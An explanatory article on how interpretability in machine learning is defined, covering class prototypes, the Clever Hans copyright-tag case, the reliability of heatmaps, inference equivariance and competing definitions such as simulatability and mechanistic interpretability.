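# Definitions of interpretability in machine learning and the role of prototypes

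## How a classifier represents a class

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make trained models understandable to people. A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so it can reach high accuracy while nobody, not even its builders, knows which properties of the input it responds to. Researchers disagree about what it would mean to interpret such a model. One influential definition describes interpretation as mapping an abstract concept in the model into a domain that people can make sense of. The concept is often a class learned by a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a list of classes. A prototype, an example that stands for a whole class, is among the most direct ways to carry out this mapping. Image classifiers dominate the discussion because people can check their answers by eye.

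### From a photograph to a probability

Suppose someone has trained a classifier to sort photographs of birds into sparrows, finches and crows, and now gives it a new photograph of a sparrow. The classifier receives the photograph as a list of numbers, usually written x. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has three brightness values for each pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 49,152 numbers. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of cats and dogs in this format for an experiment.

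The list passes through a sequence of layers, each made of many computing elements called neurons. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe a neuron as computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applying a simple nonlinear function. This function often replaces negative sums with zero. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, a group of neurons called a channel applies the same set of weights at different positions in the picture. "Unit" can refer to either a neuron or a channel.

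A program sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the correct label for each example, calculates how the error depends on each weight, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, has about 62 million of these adjustable numbers, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020).

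If the last layer before the output has 512 units, their outputs for the sparrow photograph form a list of 512 numbers, h(x), called the photograph's latent vector. The latent space is the space of all such vectors, and photographs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together in it. No one decided what the 37th number, for example, should measure, and it need not correspond to anything that has a name.

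The final step turns the latent vector into one score per class. The score for "sparrow" is

s₁ = w₁ · h(x) + b₁

where w₁ is a list of 512 weights belonging to that class, the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results", and b₁ is a constant. The finch and crow scores, s₂ and s₃, have their own weights and constants. A function called softmax then converts the scores into class probabilities:

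p(sparrow | x) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

If the three scores are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the classifier's answer is "sparrow". p(class | x) means "the probability of the class given the image x". It is the model's estimate and only compares the classes on the list with one another, so a photograph of a teapot would also receive three probabilities that add up to one.

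### Why nobody can look at the class

In the model, the class "sparrow" is the entire function that takes an image and returns a number. The word "sparrow" is only a name that the programmer attached to the first output, and the arithmetic would be the same under any other name. The 512 weights in w₁ belong to the class alone, but they mean nothing apart from the latent vector they multiply, which depends on every weight in every earlier layer. Montavon and colleagues describe output neurons as "abstract (i.e. we cannot look at them)", in contrast to the input images, which a person can look at.

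One can evaluate the function on any given image, but there are far too many possible images to evaluate it on all of them. With 256 brightness levels per value, the number of different 128-by-128 colour images has more than 118,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless static, and the function has a value on them too. Zhang and colleagues recount an experiment in which networks assigned images resembling white noise to familiar object classes with 99.99 percent confidence. A high probability for a class therefore does not guarantee that an image looks like a member of it.

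Much of the work on interpreting classes relies on two mathematical tools, gradient ascent and a probability density over images. The gradient of a class score at a given image has one entry for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the score would rise if that value alone increased slightly. Gradient ascent changes the whole image by a small step in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats until the score stops rising. The probability density, p(x), is high for the kinds of images that are common in the data and close to zero for kinds that practically never occur there.

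Many newer systems do not have a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text, such as "a sparrow", and returns a score for how well they match. The class name is therefore readable, but the model's representation of the class is still hidden and cannot be inferred from the name. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested several such models by ranking a collection of face photographs by their match to a word and comparing the highest-ranked photographs with the whole collection. For the word "person", the share of Asian women was almost 19 percentage points higher in one model's top photographs than in the full collection. The same model favoured smiling faces for the word "good".

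### What there is to explain

A question about the sparrow classifier may concern one decision or the whole class. Explaining the decision on the photograph with the twig means finding which parts of that photograph raised the sparrow score. The result is often a heatmap, a copy of the picture with the influential pixels coloured in. Explaining the class means finding what sort of image gets a high sparrow score in general, including images of sparrows in flight or in snow. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the first kind of method local and the second global. Zhang and colleagues see a continuum, with semi-local methods that explain a group of similar inputs together.

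If a classifier is linear in its inputs, each feature carries the same weight in every decision, so the difference between explaining one decision and describing the class hardly matters. In a neural network, the influential features change from picture to picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a network that classified some pictures as "ship" largely by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. A heatmap of one picture therefore reveals little about the class, and a description of the class may omit what decided a particular case.

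The word "explanation" can cause confusion here because it has a narrow and a wide sense. Montavon and colleagues use it only for the features of one input that contributed to the model's decision on that input. Many other writers use it for anything offered to help people understand a model, and "explaining a class" uses the word in this wide sense.

It also matters whether an explanation is meant to describe the model or the data behind it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then used two versions of the same method to divide the credit for each prediction among the features. The version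 that breaks the statistical ties between features gave no credit to body mass index, which the model never received. The version that preserves those ties gave it some credit, because body mass index correlates with features that the model uses.

Chen and colleagues do not regard either answer as a mistake. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model, since only the features the bank's model uses can change its decision. In their test on real loan records, changing features in the order given by the first version lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the second version's order. A biologist who cares more about the organism than about any one model may prefer the second version.

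Even then, conclusions about the world drawn from a model need caution. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a model could predict a phenomenon perfectly, and an explanation could describe the model perfectly, without the two together showing how the phenomenon works. The model may reach the right outcomes through a process that differs from the one in nature. Ruling this out requires outside evidence, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise treats a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses that still need independent tests. If the sparrow score rises with twigs, that is a fact about the classifier and probably a clue about the training photographs, but it isn't evidence about sparrows.

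Finally, methods differ in when explanation begins. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model without changing it. Some need access to the model's weights to compute gradients, but *UNBOX* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output probabilities and describes a class in words. Applied to the class "daisy", it showed that a classifier depended on background vegetation. Built-in approaches change the model's design or training so that people can read its own reasoning. For example, a bird classifier might compare parts of a photograph with parts stored from training and add up the similarities. Zhang and colleagues call post-hoc methods passive and built-in methods active. Post-hoc methods work on existing models, but they produce a separate account that may not match what the model computes. A built-in explanation is supposed to be part of the computation, but it requires training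 a new model.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known reason for wanting classes explained comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on twenty kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) examined two classifiers on it, a deep neural network and an older design called the Fisher vector classifier. The older design measures small local patterns all over a picture, records how they deviate from 256 typical patterns, and computes a linear score for each class from the resulting vector of roughly 330,000 numbers. It has no layers of neurons, but like the network, it represents "horse" as a function from images to a number.

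The Fisher vector classifier and the network performed about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45 and 81.60 percent respectively. Average precision is a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. On sheep, the network led by about 25 points. Bach and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a classifier's score for a picture and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score. The large shares fell on the horse for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they fell on the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright tag.

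Lapuschkin and colleagues later found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they erased the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to Flickr, where a program had gathered the photographs and where horse pictures very often carried a watermark. The organisers and the competitors overlooked this for years. They could not have detected the problem from the accuracy figures, because the test pictures came from the same source and the tag helped the classifier there too. Researchers call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse of around 1900 that appeared to do arithmetic but was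 responding to other cues.

There is now good reason to doubt one part of the evidence, the heatmaps. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the first set, a watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, in the second on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the first set came to rely on the watermark. The probability that they scored a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet the heatmaps barely differed between the three groups. In all of them, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread explained at most 3 percent of the variation. The five heatmap methods included two variants of relevance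 propagation, with the settings from the horse study. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps respond mainly to whatever stands out in a picture.

A heatmap that highlights a tag does not prove that the classifier uses the tag. The horse finding still seems to hold, because erasing and pasting the tag changed the classifier's answers, and that test does not rely on a heatmap.

 The edits cover individual pictures, however, and do not measure how many of the horse detections depended on the tag.

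*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar measurement for a more recent model, CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Kauffmann and colleagues put a linear layer with softmax on top of CLIP's latent vectors to distinguish eight types of truck. They found that the similarity between pictures of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the corner. When they inserted the logo into every picture, so that it no longer distinguished the classes, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. The stakes are higher in medicine. Delzer and Bender cite a model for detecting pneumonia that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays rather than the state of the lungs.

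A fault like this can be repaired in the model or in the data. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) favours repairing the data, since this also protects every model later trained on it. Either repair requires knowing about the fault, and checking heatmaps one at a time is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the heatmaps for all the horse pictures by similarity and found four strategies for the one label: a horse with its rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. Grouping comes closer to describing how the classifier represents the class, although it inherits any weakness of the heatmaps. Delzer and Bender tested the method again in 2026 and found that it struggled when the misleading feature was complex or when very few pictures lacked it.

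## Interpretation as a mapping into a domain people understand

Whether a group of heatmaps or a picture of a typical sparrow counts as an interpretation of a classifier depends on the definition. Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a predicted class, "into a domain that the human can make sense of". They define an explanation narrowly, as the features that contributed to one decision, but this also requires such a domain. For example, someone must choose pixels as the terms in which to understand the model before a heatmap can show which pixels mattered.

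Their examples of readable domains are images and texts, which a person can look at or read. Their examples of unreadable domains are abstract vector spaces, such as the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and undocumented inputs, such as sequences of unknown symbols.

Montavon and colleagues aim only at functional understanding, which is knowing which outputs a model gives for which inputs, and not at mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how its inner workings produce them. Someone who knows what sort of picture raises the sparrow score understands the classifier in their sense, even without knowing what its 512 latent numbers measure.

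Other writers adopted these definitions. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) includes a table of definitions from the literature on explainable AI, where a 2020 review by Vilone and Longo defines explanation in almost the same words.

### What the wording allows

Montavon and colleagues describe interpretation as mapping "an abstract concept", usually whatever a neuron in the top layer represents, but their wording doesn't limit the concept to classes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) applies the same idea to a network's internal components. The method collects example images for each component and places them in the latent space of a second model such as CLIP. Montavon and colleagues would call this abstract vector space unreadable, but people can make sense of it because words and pictures also have positions in it.

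Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, object to the direction of the mapping. People mostly interpret something concrete, such as an image or a text, to arrive at something abstract, its meaning. For example, someone who decides that a tweet is sarcastic has interpreted it. Montavon and colleagues' definition maps in the opposite direction, from the class to the picture. Blandfort and colleagues keep the idea of a mapping, drop the conditions on where it starts and ends, and add a "bearer", the person or machine that does the interpreting. By their definition, the sparrow classifier is an interpreter because it maps photographs to classes.

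To explain a class to somebody, a researcher turns the class into a picture, and the viewer then turns the picture into an idea of the class. Both directions matter, because the explanation fails if the viewer forms the wrong idea. Montavon and colleagues define the researcher's step, but their definition covers the viewer's step only with the phrase "can make sense of".

The definition should also require that people can understand the particular output of a mapping, not just the domain it belongs to. Suppose a mapping sends "sparrow" to an array of static that the classifier confidently labels a sparrow. The static is an image, and images are a domain people understand, so the mapping fits the definition. It is also true to the model, which does give that array a high score. But nobody can tell from the static which features of a photograph the classifier responds to.

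Whether a domain is understandable also depends on who "the human" is. A chest X-ray chosen to represent the class "pneumonia" may be clear to a radiologist but meaningless to the patient. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make the same point about vocabulary. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but a patient won't understand it. They therefore define the task as communication between a machine and one specific person. Even familiar words can be misunderstood, because an expert may give a name a different meaning than the people who labelled the training data did.

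Even a suitable reader needs to know how to read the display. Palacio and colleagues note that a heatmap means nothing until its maker and its reader agree on which colours stand for high values. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanation methods work, adds that two people may draw different meanings from one display. Some of the framework's software modules have "interpret" in their names, but Zhong stresses that running one only extracts candidate evidence. Finding out whether anybody understands the result requires observing people. A claim that something is interpretable therefore needs to specify to whom.

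### The same photograph for every class

The definition's most serious gap is that it doesn't restrict what counts as a mapping. In mathematics, a mapping is any rule that assigns to each item in one collection an item in another. A rule could therefore assign the same photograph of a meadow to "sparrow", "finch" and "crow". This rule satisfies every part of the definition, because the classes are abstract concepts and the photograph belongs to a domain people can make sense of, but people learn nothing about the classifier from it.

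A less obvious version, which is more likely to mislead people, assigns to each class the illustration next to its name in an encyclopedia. The pictures differ from class to class and look right, but the rule does not depend on the model. It would assign a picture of a horse even to the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The definition requires readability but not faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model actually computes.

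The meadow photograph has a real counterpart. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that a standard method produced nearly identical pictures for all 512 units of one layer, without changing the network's accuracy.

Montavon and colleagues could best reply that they require prototypes to be more than readable. They write that a prototype should be "interpretable and representative of the abstract learned concept", and the meadow is not representative of any of the three classes. Their method for producing prototypes also depends on the model, since it searches for an image to which the model gives a high class probability.

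They also note that this dependence can weaken. To keep the images realistic, the search can also favour images with a high probability density p(x). If this preference is too strong, they warn, the search ends up maximizing p(x) alone and may hide the model's failures. In the limit, the search would return the same highly probable image for every class, as in the meadow photograph example.

The reply defends their practice better than their definition, because representativeness is a requirement on prototypes and the definition of interpretation does not mention it. They also give no test that an interpretation can fail, and they do not define "representative" precisely. The image with the highest score need not be the most typical one, and they acknowledge that a single prototype may fail to represent a class whose high-scoring images fall into several separate groups.

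### Inference equivariance

Pietro Barbiero and co-authors have developed such a test over three papers. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat whose owner has lost the manual. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that can show numbers from 0 to 10. The owner is cold and turns the wheel from 1 to 6. The display drops from 3 to 1 and the room becomes too hot. The owner guesses that a higher wheel position means more heat and a lower number on the display, so position 4 should bring medium heat and a comfortable room. It does, and the display shows 2. The owner still does not know what the numbers measure, but can translate them into "too hot" and "comfortable" and predict what the device will do.

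Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a definition. Write m for the model, h for the user's own reasoning, and τ (the Greek letter tau) for a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, the model runs first and the user translates its output. On the right, the user translates the input first and then works out the answer without the model. The definition requires both routes to give the same answer, which Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance.

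One can picture this kind of interpretation as a square, with the model's input at the top left and its output at the top right. The user's version of the input is at the bottom left, and the user's answer is at the bottom right. The top edge represents running the model, the bottom edge represents the user's reasoning, and the two sides represent translation from top to bottom. The square "commutes" if translating the model's output gives the same answer as translating the input and reasoning from it.

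Their worked example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs, X₁ and X₂, and one output, Y. At first these are just zeros and ones. Then the user translates X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and Y as "even":

| Object | X₁ ("one") | X₂ ("red") | Y ("even") |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A one in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the zero is not red, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates to "even: yes". By the other route, (0, 0) translates to "one: no, red: no". The user knows that a digit that is not a one must be a zero, and that zero is even, so the answers agree. They also agree for the red zero, since colour does not affect parity, and for the one, where the model's 0 translates to "even: no".

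But two yes-or-no inputs allow four combinations, and the table has no row for a red one, (1, 1). A model that computes "even unless the digit is a one" would return 0 there, as the user expects. A model that computes "even if the digit is not a one, or if it is red" would return 1, and the square would fail. Both models fit all three rows of the table, but the definition requires agreement on every possible input, including untested ones.

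The user's reasoning h need not be correct about the world. If the model called every red digit even, a user who had noticed this could still predict its output perfectly. Because h belongs to a particular person, a model is interpretable or uninterpretable only relative to that person. Barbiero and colleagues also treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model is partially interpretable if the square commutes on only some inputs.

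The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag illustrates the test. A user who assumes that it recognises horses will predict its output well on photographs where horses and tags occur together. But if someone pastes the tag into a photograph of a sports car, the user will predict "no horse" and the classifier will output "horse". The encyclopedia illustration would have encouraged this wrong assumption, whereas the square exposes it, provided somebody tries the right picture.

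### Sound translation and the four symmetries

The equation alone does not rule out the meadow photograph. Suppose the user translates every output, whether sparrow, finch or crow, as "something pleasant". The user then predicts "something pleasant" for every photograph and is always right. The square commutes for any model, because the translation discards all differences between outputs. The equation is a real test only if the translation is restricted.

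The restriction that Barbiero and colleagues propose depends on a definition of "concept" as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. Every description must fit every object, and it must be impossible to add another description or object for which this would still hold. In one of their examples, "red" is paired with a red 1, a red 0 and a red object that is not a digit. No other description on their list fits all three objects, so "red" is the only description in that concept.

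A translation is sound if the translated word applies to the same objects as the original. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it into "unum" ("one") is not, because a red zero is red but is not a one. Translating "sparrow" as "something pleasant" is also unsound, because the phrase applies to finches and crows too.

Soundness concerns what a term is true of, and the term's name can be misleading. In another example, a model has an internal signal labelled "unum" that is on for zeros and another labelled "nulla" that is off for them. If the user translates "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", the square commutes, although the Latin words mean the opposite. Barbiero and colleagues note that when several translations fit the data equally well, additional information is needed to determine which one matches the user's concepts. This could be a set of examples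 that people have labelled with those concepts.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, build these ideas into four requirements. They call them symmetries because each describes something that stays the same under a transformation. They conclude that inference equivariance, a user's ability to predict the model, is essential but not enough, so they add three others. One of these is sound translation, described above, which they call concept-closure invariance.

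Information invariance lets the user replace the full input with a shorter summary, as long as the summary keeps everything relevant to the output. In the paper's example, the brightness of one pixel is irrelevant to telling cats from dogs, so a good summary would leave it out.

Structural invariance requires the model to be a kind of function the user can reason about. Their example is a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because if each input alone pushes the sum towards yes, both together must push it further, whereas the model goes back to no. A researcher who can add a correction for the case where both are on can reproduce it. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, even though both understand its inputs and output.

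Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that the four symmetries are sufficient, but concede that future work may require more. A textbook by Kevin Murphy holds that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. They reply that a definition can be universal in form and still take the particular user into account. That seems right, but the mathematics takes the user's concepts and habits of reasoning as given, and somebody still has to find out what they are.

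The proposal fixes the main problem with the older definition. One side of the equation is the model's actual output, so an interpretation that ignores the model fails wherever its answers differ from the model's. The test is still functional, like the understanding Montavon and colleagues sought. It compares only answers, and a user could predict every one of them without knowing how the layers compute them.

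### Why nobody can check the whole table

Barbiero and colleagues point out that verifying inference equivariance by checking every possible combination of inputs is intractable. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. Two inputs give four, but a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years, and the definition also requires the user's own answer for each one.

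Their main remedy is to describe inputs by a few concepts instead of by pixels. Ten yes-or-no concepts give a table of 1,024 rows, and checking one row covers every image with those ten values. This leaves fewer cases to check in the step from concepts to output, but the step from pixels to concepts still has as many possible inputs as before. If the model sometimes labels an orange digit "red", even a perfect table of concepts will not show the error.

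Another remedy is to let the user deal with only a few variables at a time. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, with a light to show which. The device as a whole is complicated, but its owner needs to understand only one knob each day. They count networks that classify inputs by comparing them with stored prototypes as examples of this approach.

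Without such a design, one can test the user on a random sample. If the user correctly predicts the model's output on 300 photographs drawn at random, the two probably disagree on less than 1 percent of photographs from the same source. (If they disagreed on exactly 1 percent, the chance of 300 correct predictions in a row would be about 5 percent.) This measures partial interpretability reasonably well for everyday use, but like the accuracy figures, it would have missed the copyright tag.

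Explaining a finished model from outside makes the checking even harder. Barbiero and colleagues observe that when people study a simpler substitute for the original model, two squares have to commute, one between the original and the substitute and one between the substitute and the user. They apply the same reasoning to post-hoc methods that score feature importance.

### What a handful of prototypes can establish

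A prototype is one row in the table, an image together with the model's response to it. Three prototypes for three classes make three rows. They can help a user form an idea of how the classifier behaves, which is the h in the equation, but whether that idea is correct depends on all the other rows.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a user who knows only a function's extremes can conclude little about its other values. In their setup, the user learns which inputs give the lowest and highest values, and what those values are, then has to predict the value for a new input. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the distance between the two values, and for neural networks in general, no other way of using the two examples guarantees a smaller error. The user cannot even be sure whether the new value is closer to the highest or the lowest, because for any such function there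 is another with the same extremes and very different values in between.

The difficulty arises even for simple functions. Suppose two models each compute a score as a weighted sum of two features between 0 and 1. The first model uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second uses 0.1 and 0.9. Both score 0 when the features are absent and 1 when both are fully present, so their lowest- and highest-scoring inputs are identical. But when only the first feature is fully present, the first model gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Similarly, a prototype that showed a beak and a twig together would leave it unclear which of them the sparrow score depends on.

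These guarantees are for a user who knows nothing else, but real users usually know or assume a good deal. Research on teaching shows how much such knowledge and assumptions can help. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) defines a teaching set as a collection of labelled examples that fits only one function in a known class of functions. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of examples needed for the function that is hardest to single out.

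The table of digits illustrates this. If the user already knows that the model looks at only one of the two inputs and returns either its value or the opposite, only four functions are possible. The row for the zero in another colour reduces them to two, "not one" and "not red", and the row for the red zero eliminates "not red". Two examples are now enough to identify the function, where three were not before, because the prior knowledge had already ruled out most of the possibilities. The user can then predict the model's output for the red one without having seen it.

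*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) likewise describes a problem in which two well-chosen examples are enough because the teacher knows how the learner will use them. The best examples may look nothing like prototypes. If a learner knows that a classifier separates crows from sparrows by a cut-off in body length, the most useful pair is a bird just above the cut-off and a bird just below it. A typical crow and a typical sparrow would show only that the cut-off is somewhere in the wide gap between their lengths.

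People who look at a prototype of a sparrow usually assume that the classifier recognizes birds roughly as they do, and they use that assumption to guess how it scores images they have not seen. If the assumption is true, a few pictures may be enough. Pictures can refute the assumption but cannot establish it. A high sparrow score for one image without a bird proves that the score does not require a bird, and such an image could exist however many good-looking sparrows people have seen.

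## Other definitions of interpretability and where they disagree

The mapping definition is one of many competing definitions. Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and found that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they wanted interpretability for largely unrelated reasons. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

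The other definitions are easier to compare when we apply them all to the same models. Suppose we have three bird classifiers. The first is a lookup table with a row for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of twenty yes-or-no features, such as "streaked breast", and each row stores a class name. The second is a linear model that scores each class by a weighted sum of 10,000 named features. The third is a neural network that comes with one picture per class, and each picture looks convincingly like the right bird.

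### Predicting a decision and understanding its cause

Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This definition has the advantage that researchers can measure how well users do so. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the matching experiment forward simulation. Participants see an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) mentions an experiment that scored people by how far their estimates fell from a linear model's output, but notes that no standard procedure exists.

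A person with the lookup table can predict every result, since twenty yes-or-no answers lead to the right row, but nobody could remember all million rows without it. Nobody can add up 10,000 terms efficiently either, although a user might guess well if a few dozen weights are much larger than the rest. An experiment is needed to find out whether the pictures help anyone predict the network's output.

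A different definition of interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Its usual source is Tim Miller's review of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), though Palacio and colleagues attribute nearly the same wording to Biran and Cotton. Miller turned to the social sciences because AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and so produced explanations that didn't satisfy the people who needed them.

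The lookup table shows how far the two definitions can differ. If someone asks why it classified a bird as a sparrow, the complete answer is that the row for that combination of input values contains the word "sparrow". That is the cause, but it gives the person almost nothing to understand. The linear model does better because each feature's contribution is exactly its weight times its value, and one can list the largest contributions. However, if the score comes from thousands of small contributions, no short list explains it fairly. The picture of a typical sparrow does not give the cause of any particular decision.

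Sometimes the cause also lies partly outside the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. A user who noticed this pattern could have predicted the model's output. But the pattern arose because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, and a user who didn't know this might have used the model to decide who could go without aggressive treatment.

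### Following the calculation

Lipton separates several meanings of interpretability, and the best known is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can use an input and the model's parameters to work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. This matches the common view that a linear model with few nonzero weights is more interpretable than one with many.

Lipton notes that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The lookup table fails the first and passes the second. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that each rule in a model may be simple, but a person cannot work out the decision by thought alone when there are a very large number of rules. The linear model fails both versions. Computing a single class score would take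 almost 14 hours at five seconds per multiplication. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy model of any of these types.

Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. The linear model seems to meet this requirement, since every feature has a name and every weight gives the strength of an association, but Lipton warns that such weights are fragile. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The names may also be unreliable. The online essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that a variable labelled "tree" is no easier to check than an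 unlabelled neuron, because the label doesn't affect what the variable tracks. If a faulty program fills in the feature "streaked breast", the intuitive explanation of that feature's weight will be wrong.

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but deep networks have no comparable guarantee. Later, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* use the term for the procedure that leads from an input to an output. A deep network with published weights doesn't meet Lipton's definition but arguably meets the later one, since anyone can inspect each multiplication.

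Lipton's remaining category, post-hoc interpretability, covers anything useful that one can learn from a trained model without finding out how it works. It includes the pictures of the network's classes and the reasons people give for their own decisions. Lipton observes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. This comparison supports post-hoc interpretation but also shows its risk, because people's stated reasons can mislead. For example, admissions officers have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real reason was discrimination. Lipton therefore asks anyone who offers a post-hoc interpretation to state its objective and show that the interpretation meets it.

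### Describing the mechanism or the structure

Other definitions require an account of how the model works inside. Leilani Gilpin and co-authors wrote in 2018 that the goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in a way that humans can understand (quoted in Beisbart and Räz, 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). One more demanding definition, from the now large field of mechanistic interpretability, is reverse engineering a model's computations into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts" that give a detailed causal understanding (quoted in Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026, *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*).

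The reason for demanding this much is safety. Seet and colleagues object to Miller's definition because an explanation can satisfy a human observer and still misdescribe the model, and producing plausible explanations does not make a model safer. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that society needs to know how trained systems work as a whole for those systems to be safe, and that other approaches to explanation fail to show this.

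The mechanistic definition also includes a test, which Seet and colleagues take from Atticus Geiger and co-authors. Suppose a researcher believes that the bird network checks for a short bill and a streaked breast and answers "sparrow" if it finds both, and that one group of neurons carries information about the bill. The researcher runs the network on a crow, records the values of those neurons, and inserts them while the network processes a sparrow. If the account is right, the network should respond as if the sparrow had a crow's bill. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and an account that predicts the results of such swaps is a faithful abstraction of the network.

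The lookup table passes easily, since its mechanism is to find the row and return the entry, and the linear model also passes. The network fails because a picture of a class does not identify any step of the computation.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) also focuses on a model's inner workings. It defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate those workings and how the model reaches its output. By this definition, interpretability depends on the model's form, not on the data or any knowledge of the field. The paper's example is Newton's law of gravity, which is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its true value or is set to 1. One can tell from the law's form alone that closed orbits are possible. The paper uses "explainability" for a separate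 property, the model's connection to what scientists already know.

They separate the two because a scientist can have one with very little of the other. Astronomers describe the density of dark matter halos with formulas whose every parameter they understand, yet they cannot explain why the formulas have that shape. Conversely, physicists may not understand the inner workings of a fast neural network that imitates a trusted simulation, yet know well from the simulation when to rely on the network.

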